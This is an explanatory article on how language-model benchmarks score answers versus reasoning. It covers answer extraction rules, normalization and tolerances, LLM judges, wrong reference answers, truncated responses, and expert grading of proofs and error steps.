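# Answer-only scoring as a cheaper substitute for scoring the reasoning in AI benchmarks

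## What is being compared, and what it means for one score to replace another

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the responses. Researchers give several models the same items and compare their average scores. Most items come with a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. A model usually writes out its working step by step before giving its answer, and this working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

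Answer-only scoring ignores the model's written reasoning, or trace. A grader, usually a program, finds the final answer, compares it with the reference answer and awards 1 or 0. Reasoning-aware scoring bases some or all of the credit on the trace, so a person, a second language model (an LLM judge) or, where the steps are formal enough, a program has to check it. Answer-only scoring costs far less and is the norm. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, while 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% human ratings.

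### One problem, marked twice

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model response that shows how a solution can be marked right for its answer and wrong for its reasoning. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The reference answer is 12. The model correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

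This response earns full marks under answer-only scoring but none under a rule that also requires correct steps. It is an unsound correct answer, meaning that the final answer is right but the written reasoning does not establish it. One could reasonably object that the arithmetic was fine and only the English was wrong, because "sound" has no single definition and each study needs its own.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, look instead for unsound shortcuts. For example, a model can solve a quadratic equation by deriving the roots with the formula, or it can try numbers until some fit. Every check in such a search may be correct arithmetic, so a grader looking for false steps could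 easily pass it. Ren and colleagues count the search as unsound when it replaces the step that the item is meant to test, but accept it when trial is a legitimate method and the search covers all the candidates. Their derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of items that a model answers correctly without an unsound shortcut.

Other papers define sound reasoning differently again, so a rate of correct answers with unsound reasoning means little without the definition used. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, requires a valid derivation as well as a correct formula when the question asks for a derivation. It accepts any valid derivation and does not penalize errors that the model explicitly corrects. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) uses a program that applies each written operation, such as adding 12 to both sides, to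 the original equation, and gives credit only if both the resulting form and the final answer are right.

### The four cases

The table sorts one model's responses to 100 items by whether the answer is right and whether the reasoning is sound. The counts are invented.

| Response | Items | Answer-only credit | Credit if answer and reasoning must both be right | Credit for reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
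| Right answer, sound reasoning | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right answer, unsound reasoning | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong answer, unsound reasoning | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 60 | 65 |

The 15 correct answers with unsound reasoning account for the whole gap between 75 and 60, and they make up a fifth of the answers that earned credit. The five answers marked wrong despite sound reasoning represent responses with a copying slip in the last line, answers that the marking program misread, and items whose reference answer is wrong.

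Two methods can give the same total and still score individual items differently. If there had been ten correct answers with unsound reasoning and ten wrong answers with sound reasoning, answer-only scoring and scoring of the reasoning alone would both have given 70, but they would have scored 20 of the 100 items differently.

### Where the contrast came from

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. Each problem comes with a worked solution in ordinary language, but in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) marked models on the final answer alone. They also trained a verifier, a model that rates candidate solutions to pick the best one, using solutions they labelled correct or incorrect by their final answer. They acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct would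 contain flawed reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, studied this weakness in a training experiment. They compared outcome-based feedback, which depends on the final answer, with process-based feedback, which covers each step. On GSM8K, the model that learned from final answers got 23.5% wrong, and the model that learned to imitate human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Annotators then read the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers. They found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's. These rates imply that the outcome-trained model reached a right answer without a bad step on about 61% of items, compared with about 69% for the other model. The final answers alone show a gap of about one point. The size of the difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both raters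 must object and rises to 31.7% if one objection is enough.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset and collected 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps. They trained one reward model (a rater of candidate solutions, like the verifier above) on outcomes and another on steps, then used each to pick the best of many solutions. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the step-trained model's picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model's. The two training sets were not directly comparable, but step labels also did better in a smaller controlled experiment.

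Lightman and colleagues graded the picks of both reward models by final answer. They showed that step labels can train a reward model that picks better solutions, which leaves open whether final answers suffice for comparing models. Later theory on the other side is also about training. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. Benchmark makers took the terms "outcome" and "process" from research on training, but they need separate evidence on whether answer-only scores are enough to compare models.

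### Putting models in the same order

Calling answer-only scoring a good substitute for reasoning-aware scoring may mean any of three things: that it ranks models in the same order, that it distinguishes close models as reliably, or that it supports the same conclusion about how well a model reasons. Each claim needs different evidence. I illustrate all three with five invented models, each scored on 100 items. Model A is from the table above.

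| Model | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning | Unsound share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 60 | 20% |
| B | 70 | 48 | 31% |
| C | 62 | 37 | 40% |
| D | 55 | 26 | 53% |
| E | 44 | 15 | 66% |

Both scores give the order A, B, C, D, E. Such agreement is usually measured by a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). One such measure, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs of models that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models make ten pairs, all in agreement here, so tau is 1. If B had only 35 sound answers, it would drop below C, leaving nine pairs in agreement and one reversed, and tau would be (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) notes that the share of reversed pairs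 is (1 − tau)/2, which in this case is 0.1, or one pair in ten.

Spearman's rho is calculated from each model's change in rank. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared changes and n is the number of models. In the same swap, B and C each move one place, so S is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The swap lowers tau by 0.2 but rho by only 0.1, so a tau from one study is not directly comparable with a rho from another.

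Ties also affect tau. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) distinguishes plain tau from tau-b, which adjusts for them. If A and B tied on right answers and the other nine pairs agreed, plain tau would be 0.9 and tau-b would be 9/√(9 × 10), or about 0.95. Ties and near-ties become common when the best models answer nearly every item correctly. Ren and colleagues found that 99.5% of 200 solutions to easy mathematics problems had the right answer, so a better model could score at most half a percentage point higher.

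A high coefficient can also hide considerable changes in rank among models with similar scores. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at companies. It compares benchmark results with real cases and does not involve reasoning traces. Across 12 models, rho between the two rankings was 0.92, but the model in second place on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the models in fourth to eighth place scored almost alike. The two rankings agreed on which model was the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, so they disagreed on about seven of the 66. That level of agreement is excellent for weeding out weak models, but less reliable for choosing between two neighbours near the top.

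### Telling close models apart

Model A's 75 right answers out of 100 can be read as its accuracy on those particular items or as an estimate of its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, makes this distinction. People usually care about the wider population, and the estimate depends partly on which items happened to be chosen. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one draw of items to another. For right-or-wrong marks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. For model A that is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66.5% to 83.5%.

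Model B, with 70 right answers, has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the two models had taken different tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.3² + 4.6²), or 6.3 points, and a 5-point lead would mean very little. But they answered the same items, and Miller recommends comparing them item by item. If only A was right on seven items, only B was right on two, and both had the same result on the other 91, the standard error of the difference is √((0.09 − 0.05²)/100), or 3.0 points. The lead is then 1.7 standard errors, below the customary threshold of 1.96.

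Models also vary between attempts at the same item, and averaging repeated attempts reduces this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates how far apart two models' scores must be for the difference to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming items. At around 50% accuracy, the gap must be 11 points if the comparison is unpaired, 8 if it is paired, and only 2 to 4 if it is paired and averaged over repeated attempts. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

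Discrimination here means how well a score separates models that differ in ability, beyond what chance would produce. For two models, a simple measure is the difference between their scores divided by the standard error of that difference, which is 1.7 for A and B under answer-only scoring. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean only how widely the scores spread. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that spread alone is a poor guide. It tested whether a benchmark's ranking of small models would hold for larger ones. The ratio of the scores' spread to their noise predicted this well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither spread nor noise did so alone.

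The reasoning-aware scores of A and B are 60 and 48. Suppose that A alone earned credit on 16 items and B alone on four. The standard error of the difference is then 4.3 points, so A's 12-point lead is 2.8 standard errors. Both scoring methods put A ahead, but only the reasoning-aware lead is large enough to separate the two models.

That calculation assumes every verdict on the reasoning is correct. If an LLM judge instead reversed each verdict at random with probability one in five, the expected lead would shrink from 12 points to 7.2, the marks of A and B would differ on about 39 items instead of 20, and the standard error would rise to 6.2 points. Discrimination would fall to 1.2, lower than with plain answer matching. So whether scoring the reasoning discriminates better than answer matching depends on the size of the true gap and the quality of the grading.

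### Supporting the same statement about reasoning

Answer-only scoring ranks the five invented models in the same order as scoring the reasoning, but its scores would mislead anyone who took them as a measure of sound reasoning. Model E gets 44 answers right but reasons soundly to only 15 of them. Model A scores 1.7 times as high as E on answers and four times as high on sound solutions. No fixed discount would convert one score into the other, because the share of right answers reached by unsound reasoning ranges from 20% to 66% across the models. Correcting the scores would require grading at least some of each model's reasoning.

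Psychologists have long used the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score provides evidence for a claim about the thing it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, which is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by giving models word problems and checking for an exact match with the reference answer. Treating a match as evidence of reasoning assumes that models rarely reach right answers any other way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that different measures of the same ability should show some convergence. A high rank correlation between answer-only scores and reasoning scores is evidence of convergence, but it does not make 75 on one equivalent to 75 on the other.

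Whether this matters depends on the use. Uesato and colleagues consider final-answer error a fairly complete measure where people can check the answers quickly and reliably, but point out that in education people may want the steps themselves. A school choosing a tutoring model would care that E's explanations mostly fail.

Scoring the reasoning has its own limit, because a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues warned. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, likewise hold that a trace can open parts of the process to inspection without faithfully recording it. A grader can therefore certify only the written argument. In a proof or a tutor's explanation, that argument is the product itself, but it is only indirect evidence of how the model arrives at its answers.

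## Scoring the answer: how it is done and where it goes wrong

Answer-only scoring gives each response a 1 or 0 in several steps. The prompt asks for the answer in a fixed form. A program then finds the answer in the response, rewrites it in standard notation and compares it with the reference answer. An LLM may judge any answer the program could not match. A fault in any step produces the same 0 as a failure to solve the problem. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models and found that changing a single setting could shift a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Replacing each benchmark's own procedure with a standardized one moved nine of the ten models at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

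### Finding the answer in the response

A typical prompt tells the model to put its answer in a box or after the word "Answer:". This makes the answer easier to find, but a strict format can make the model less likely to reason first. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) measured both effects on multiple-choice questions with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Extraction by text patterns agreed almost perfectly with human readers when the prompt prescribed the format, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.98. Kappa fell to 0.84 when the models reasoned step by step.

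Using patterns to extract answers also hid the benefit of reasoning. With the patterns, average accuracy was 57.6% for step-by-step reasoning and 57.7% for the prescribed format. With a language model fine-tuned to extract answers, it was 60.3% and 58.0%. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step responses.

The choice of rule can change the score far more than this. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K test problems in three ways. Taking the last number in the response gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a prescribed marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, based on phrases such as "answer is" or a final equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often took a number from an intermediate step.

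Extraction rules affect some models more than others. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules on five reasoning models. Two of the models, labelled R1 in the table, were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger R1. The table gives the GSM8K scores in percent. The last row gives the scores when the model is sent a second request, as explained below.

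| How the answer was found | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit's strict rule | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Toolkit's flexible rule | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Variants of "the answer is" | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Second request | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

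R1-Qwen3-8B leads Qwen3-32B by 52 points under the flexible rule but trails it by 8 when the prompt specifies a format. The standard errors described earlier do not account for this, because a bad rule fails in the same way whichever items are sampled.

### Asking again, or asking another model

For the second request, Jo and colleagues gave the model its original prompt and its own response, added the prefix "Answer:", and let it reply without further reasoning. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, every model scored 1.2 to 5.0 points higher with this method than with the best extraction rule. Among the three Qwen3 models, the 32B moved from second to first, ahead of the 14B, and the 8B stayed last. It is reassuring that the largest model now came first, but it doesn't prove that the method is more accurate. Better evidence comes from 300 responses on which the two methods disagreed, where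 the second request matched human readings of the response far more often.

The second request is meant only to retrieve the answer, but it can also contribute to it. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU responses broke off before the reasoning had finished, and a model asked to choose a letter at that point may guess. When Qwen3-8B supplied the final answers for R1-Llama-8B's reasoning, the score was 72.5%, compared with 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B supplied its own. Some of the gain probably came from Qwen3-8B's own knowledge. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, which seems right.

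The method is most useful where ordinary extraction fails. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a test of models' environmental decisions, tight length limits left about 95% of two reasoning models' responses unreadable. The researchers then let the models finish, extracted the choice in a structured form and made one follow-up request if that failed, which raised the readable share to 96–100%. They also recorded which method produced each answer, so readers can see how much of a score depends on the follow-up.

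A separate extraction model has a similar weakness. Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder, a pair of models trained to extract answers, responses that committed to no option, so the correct output was "no valid answer". On one set of school science questions, the larger xFinder model still returned a letter in up to 67.6% of cases, and in that test 82.3% of its letters matched the answer key. It was apparently solving the questions itself and attributing its answers to the model under test.

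An audit of the extractor can be small. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, sampled 100 responses and had GPT-4o check whether each extracted answer matched the response, regardless of whether the answer was correct. A person reviewed the five that GPT-4o flagged and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case.

### Normalizing and matching

Normalizing means rewriting equivalent answers in one notation before comparing them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) documents typical limits. Its rule for GSM8K treats 64, 64.0 and 64.00 as the same answer. Its rule for the MATH dataset accepts different typesetting commands for one half, but does not match the fraction 1/2 with 0.5. A response with no boxed answer counts as wrong, even if its last sentence gives the right answer.

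Answers in words are even harder to score. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, asked each question with and without the relevant policy clause. It counted a model as failing at reasoning if it was wrong both times, which happened in 168 of 3,042 cases. But exact matching had rejected "the entire limb" because the reference answer joined the words with an underscore, and "2-6" because the reference used a dash of a different length. *AusClinBench* then gave nine items a closed list of possible answers, and the count fell to 77, entirely because of those items. However, the lists also let models guess, with a 1.3% to 25% chance of being right. On one item, accuracy without the clause rose from 0% to 96%, which may mean that the models had known the answer all along or that the list gave it away.

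For numbers, the usual solution is a tolerance. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025), in *ENGTRACE*, describe an unusually careful one. Their benchmark, EngTrace, generates engineering problems from 150 templates and also checks derivations, but its answer check works independently. A stated value ŷ matches the reference value y if, for some permitted unit conversion c,

|cŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002|y|, min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y|), u(y)).

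Here u(x) is one unit in the last digit shown, so u(248) is 1 and u(0.25) is 0.01. The rule always allows an error of 0.2%. It allows more if the response shows fewer digits, but this extra allowance stops at 1% of the reference value. The last term allows one unit in the reference value's own last digit. Suppose the reference answer is 248.3 mm:

| Answer given | Distance from reference | Allowed distance | Match |
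|---|---|---|---|
| 248 mm | 0.3 mm | 1.0 mm | Yes |
| 249.5 mm | 1.2 mm | 0.5 mm | No |
| 0.25 m | 1.7 mm | 2.5 mm | Yes |
| 0.2 m | 48.3 mm | 2.5 mm | No |

The answer 0.25 m passes because it is the reference value correctly rounded to two figures, even though it is further from that value than 249.5 mm is. The 1% limit rules out answers like 0.2 m, which would otherwise pass because one unit in its last digit is 100 mm.

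Gull and colleagues found that the check agreed with domain experts on 93.0% of 300 responses. This figure is slightly inflated because they had used the same study to adjust the check. Halving or doubling the tolerance did not reverse the order of any two models whose scores differed significantly. Precision still matters when scores are near the maximum. The check judged 126 answers from the five best models incorrect, and 38 of these were within 0.2% of the target on questions that specified the number of digits.

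Formulas have to be checked for symbolic equivalence. A computer algebra program such as SymPy can confirm that x(x + 1) and x² + x are equivalent, but it may fail on an unfamiliar layout. Many benchmarks therefore apply rule-based checks first and send only the rejected answers to an LLM judge, as *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) does. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, shows how much may depend on the judge. Of 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B, the rules accepted 739 and the judge another 1,753, which raised the score from 11.0% to 37.1%. Many of the answers the judge added were the reference answer written in another form, such as an interval in place of an inequality. The judge can only raise a score, though, because it never rechecks answers that the rules wrongly accepted.

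### LLM judges that only compare answers

Comparing two answers is much easier for a judge than deciding whether a solution is correct. The prompt in *CorpusQA* (2026) tells the judge to determine whether two answers are equivalent "without attempting to solve the original problem". Other prompts spell out what counts as equivalent. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reproduces one, from a science olympiad benchmark, that tells the judge to accept 6.69 for 6.7, equivalent algebra and alternative names for a compound.

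Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a reference answer helps a grader on MATH problems, where a rule-based program could supply the true verdicts. They used Scott's pi, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it only had to match them to one. Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached 0.97 at matching. On questions with answers in ordinary language, recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did.

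A matching judge can therefore be cheap to run. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the open model GPT OSS 20B, at low reasoning effort and with the same grading prompts, to grade many answers to olympiad mathematics problems. The two models gave the same grade on 99.25% of 2,000 randomly chosen answers. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both models make, and short mathematical answers are a favourable case for matching.

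Some combinations of judge and prompt can fail completely. Jo and colleagues used a published grading prompt with several judges on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Qwen3-32B marked 3.1% of its own answers correct, while R1-Llama-8B marked 93.9% of the same answers correct. String matching after a second request gave 55.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute the judges' disagreement to bias. Whatever the cause, testing both judges on a few dozen answers with known verdicts would have revealed the problem before they graded anything.

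### Multiple choice or free answers

Multiple choice avoids most of the matching problem, since the answer is one of a few letters. But the options can contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question. A language model wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, which seems to have made the right ones easier to spot.

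These figures show how much a model could exploit such shortcuts, but a model that sees the question may not use them. Without the special training, the same Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro's options alone. The effect on ordinary scoring is still large. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest MATH problems in both formats, agreement between its multiple-choice results and the correctness of its free-form answers was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but could not produce the right answer without the options.

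Rankings also changed when the researchers removed the options from suitable questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and matched the models' free-form answers to the reference answers. Several commercial chat models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose in the ranking, while some open models with strong multiple-choice results fell. Scores on GPQA Diamond dropped by more than 20%, which again left the best models room to improve.

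Averaged over 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, because models write longer responses when they are given options. They often solve the problem first, find that their result is not on the list, and then try again or work through the options one by one.

Converting the multiple-choice questions to open-answer ones also removed more than half of them, because they made sense only with their options or had several valid answers. Those that remained leaned towards science and engineering. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers. Even so, practice has moved towards open answers. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, lists GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy evaluations. The company's current index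 includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions with open answers that an LLM compares with the reference answers.

Evaluators who keep the multiple-choice format must still choose between extracting a letter from the model's written response and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. On one cybersecurity benchmark, this choice reversed the ranking of two models. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% by extraction and 86.6% by probability, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% by extraction and 59.2% by probability.

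### Wrong reference answers

Answer-only scoring depends on the reference answer being right. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. They judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For one question, on metal fatigue, the reference answer is based on a maximum of 10 million load cycles, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

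The 99 questions were all text-only problems that required several steps and an exact answer, so the 16% error rate does not apply to the whole exam. On such a set, a model that got all the physics right could score only about 84%. If the errors were spread evenly across the questions and no model reproduced them, a true 5-point lead would shrink to 4.2 points, while a model that had memorized the answer key's errors would gain points.

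Disagreement between models and a reference answer is a useful but weak sign that the reference is wrong. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models contradicted the reference answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them, confirmed 238 errors and dismissed 653 flags as false alarms. Consensus among models therefore justifies checking a reference answer, but isn't enough to justify changing it. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a systematic revision of Humanity's Last Exam, allows its comparison judge to reply "Uncertain" and uses the judge's replies only as diagnostic signals.

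### Missing answers

Some responses contain no answer to extract, often because they hit a limit on length. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with limits from 8 to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and accuracy rose from 0.08% to 93.18%. At 256 tokens it was 51.55%, a believable score for a mediocre model, but 59.2% of the responses had hit the limit. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 changed only seven of the 1,319 answers and increased the average length by about 1%. A generous limit therefore adds little text when most responses end on their own.

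Other settings can prevent a model from answering at all. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark that stopped generation at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off before it reached an answer and lowered its score by 85.9 points. Another benchmark set a limit of five tokens on a service that required a limit of at least 16, so every request to GPT-5.4 failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the scoring program found a few matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

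Benchmark makers must then decide whether to count a missing answer as wrong or leave it out of the calculation. The choice hardly matters when nearly every response is readable. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) leaves out unreadable responses, which were only 71 of 102,048. But in one of the cybersecurity tasks, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions, both correct. It scored 100% if the other 998 were left out and 0.2% if they counted as wrong. Neither score was close to the 70.9% it got under the standardized procedure of Berriche and colleagues.

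Among strong models, even a few missing answers can decide the ranking. On EngTrace, GLM-5.3 came seventh of eleven with a score of 0.950. Of its 2,250 responses, 99 were empty because the model had used up its output limit. Counting only the responses that state an answer raises its score to about 0.994 and puts it first. Gull and colleagues count the empty responses as failures because answering within the limit is part of their task. That is fair for a user who will face the same limit, but seventh place is misleading as a measure of how well GLM-5.3 can do engineering problems. First place may be misleading too, because the problems that exhaust the limit are probably harder than average. It would be better to run those 99 cases again with a higher limit.

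### A checklist for suspicious scores

These checks help to tell a scoring fault from a model's failure. Most of them need only the stored responses.

1. Count the empty, truncated and unreadable responses for each model, and compare that share with the gaps between the models. For GLM-5.3, 4.4% was worth six places. If truncation is common, raise the limit until it nearly disappears and the score stops rising.
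2. Read some raw responses from any model that scores surprisingly low. Error messages and reasoning that stops after one line are easy to recognize. So is a prompt's placeholder copied out as the answer, a fault that Berriche and colleagues also found.
3. Score the same responses with a second extraction rule. If the order of the models changes, read the responses on which the two rules disagree.
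4. Calculate the score both over all items and over answered items only, and publish the rule for missing answers.
5. Check a random sample of the answers that earned no credit for correct answers in another notation. Check some that earned credit as well, because a second-stage judge never sees them.
6. Test the LLM judge on pairs with known verdicts, including rephrased correct answers, near misses and responses that give no answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses a separate prompt to sort out unfinished responses before any comparison.
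7. Work through the reference answer again wherever most of the strong models contradict it, above all if they agree with one another.
8. Correct the fault and see whether the error persists. One of the *AusClinBench* items that received a closed list of answers depends on a clause that allows exceptions. Even with the list, and with the clause in the prompt, only 15 of 28 models answered it correctly, which points to a real failure.

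## Scoring the reasoning: methods and how reliable they are

Unlike a final answer, a derivation can be wrong in one line and right in all the others, or contain only true statements and still fail to prove its conclusion. Graders therefore have to choose which faults to look for, and the five methods below differ in that choice. Researchers usually test a grader by comparing it with experts, so how much the experts agree with one another also matters.

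### Experts grade the whole proof

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 research-level problems from mathematicians that each require a proof. A model may use mathematical software and web search before it submits its proof. The mathematician who set the problem then reads the proof alongside a sample solution, without knowing which model wrote it. The grade is 0 for no progress, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution. The grader also marks four kinds of error, such as faulty logic or invented references, and four kinds of achievement, such as a correct result or a real insight.

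One problem asks for a closed formula for the number of certain graphs with three edges. GPT-5 found one and got 3 points. Grok-4 got 2 for a brief sketch whose formula still contained a long sum. The score thus reflects one specialist's judgment of how far the submitted argument gets.

To test the scale, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers to 43 questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. They report about 90% agreement on the progress score, but this counts grades one point apart as agreeing. The two grades were identical in only 56.2% of pairs. Graders who picked from the four grades at random would be within one point 62.5% of the time and identical 25% of the time. The grades are clearly informative, but the difference between a 2 and a 3 on a single proof means little.

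The two graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty, where chance alone would give about half or more. Some of the people who graded second marked a proof down because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. The people who wrote the problems should make this mistake less often. They also grade every model's answer to their own problem, so a harsh writer lowers all the models' scores together.

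### Finding the first false step

Yeadon and colleagues asked three models for numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which gave 237 solutions. For each one, the grader records the first step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps. Some rules settle the doubtful cases:

- A false statement counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it.
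- A missing proof does not count, and neither does an unsupported but plausible claim.
- Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is.

Yeadon and colleagues have the grader record the earliest error in a solution rather than the most damaging one, because deciding which error caused the wrong answer requires a second, less reliable judgement. For example, if a body falls from height R but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R, the grader records step 2, even if a separate mistake in step 7 determines the final answer.

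The method therefore detects false statements, which is not quite the same as detecting failed arguments. Of the 24 solutions with a correct answer and an error, only two had an error that broke the argument for the answer. A solution that skips the hardest part of the derivation can pass if everything it states is true.

In a pilot study, six annotators labelled the same 18 solutions. Their pairwise agreement was 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct, 0.859 on whether the solution contained an error, and 0.434 on which step contained the first error, or 0.643 if neighbouring steps counted as agreement. For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the solutions and two LLMs debated every solution. When the physicists and the LLMs both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choices. The lead author settled the disagreements without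 seeing which side had proposed which label. The labels are therefore fairly dependable on whether a solution contains an error, but the location of the error needs a second check.

LLMs vary greatly at this task. Without the reference answer, Fable 5 caught 72.6% of the faulty solutions and passed 96.1% of the sound ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash caught 97.2% of the faulty solutions but also flagged 92% of the sound ones. It would rank first if the judges were compared only on recall, the share of faulty solutions they catch. On average, the eight LLM judges correctly identified the step with the error in 26.1% of the faulty solutions.

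### Matching milestones and recalculating the arithmetic

Gull and colleagues avoid much of this judging because the programs that generate EngTrace's problems also calculate every intermediate quantity. In one template, either of two identical pumps can keep a cooling loop running. If each pump lasts 2,600 hours on average, the first failure comes after an average of 1,300 hours. The surviving pump lasts another 2,600 on average, so the loop runs for an average of 3,900. The milestones are the computed values that the question does not give, here 1,300 and 3,900.

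A program searches the whole response for each milestone and accepts any value within 0.5%, allowing for a change of unit. An LLM judge then receives the names and correct values of the milestones the program missed and labels each one reached, not needed or missing. Milestone coverage is the number reached divided by the total, so a milestone labelled not needed counts the same as a missing one. A response that goes straight to the textbook result, 1.5 × 2,600 = 3,900, would cover only half of the milestones. Coverage measures how much of the reference solution a response follows, and a low value can mean that the model took a good algebraic shortcut.

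Two other checks look for errors. The first recomputes each displayed calculation that it can parse and rejects incorrect ones, such as 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300, where the result should be 0.95263. In the second, the LLM judge receives the remaining steps with the reference solution and decides whether each step contains a conceptual or calculation error.

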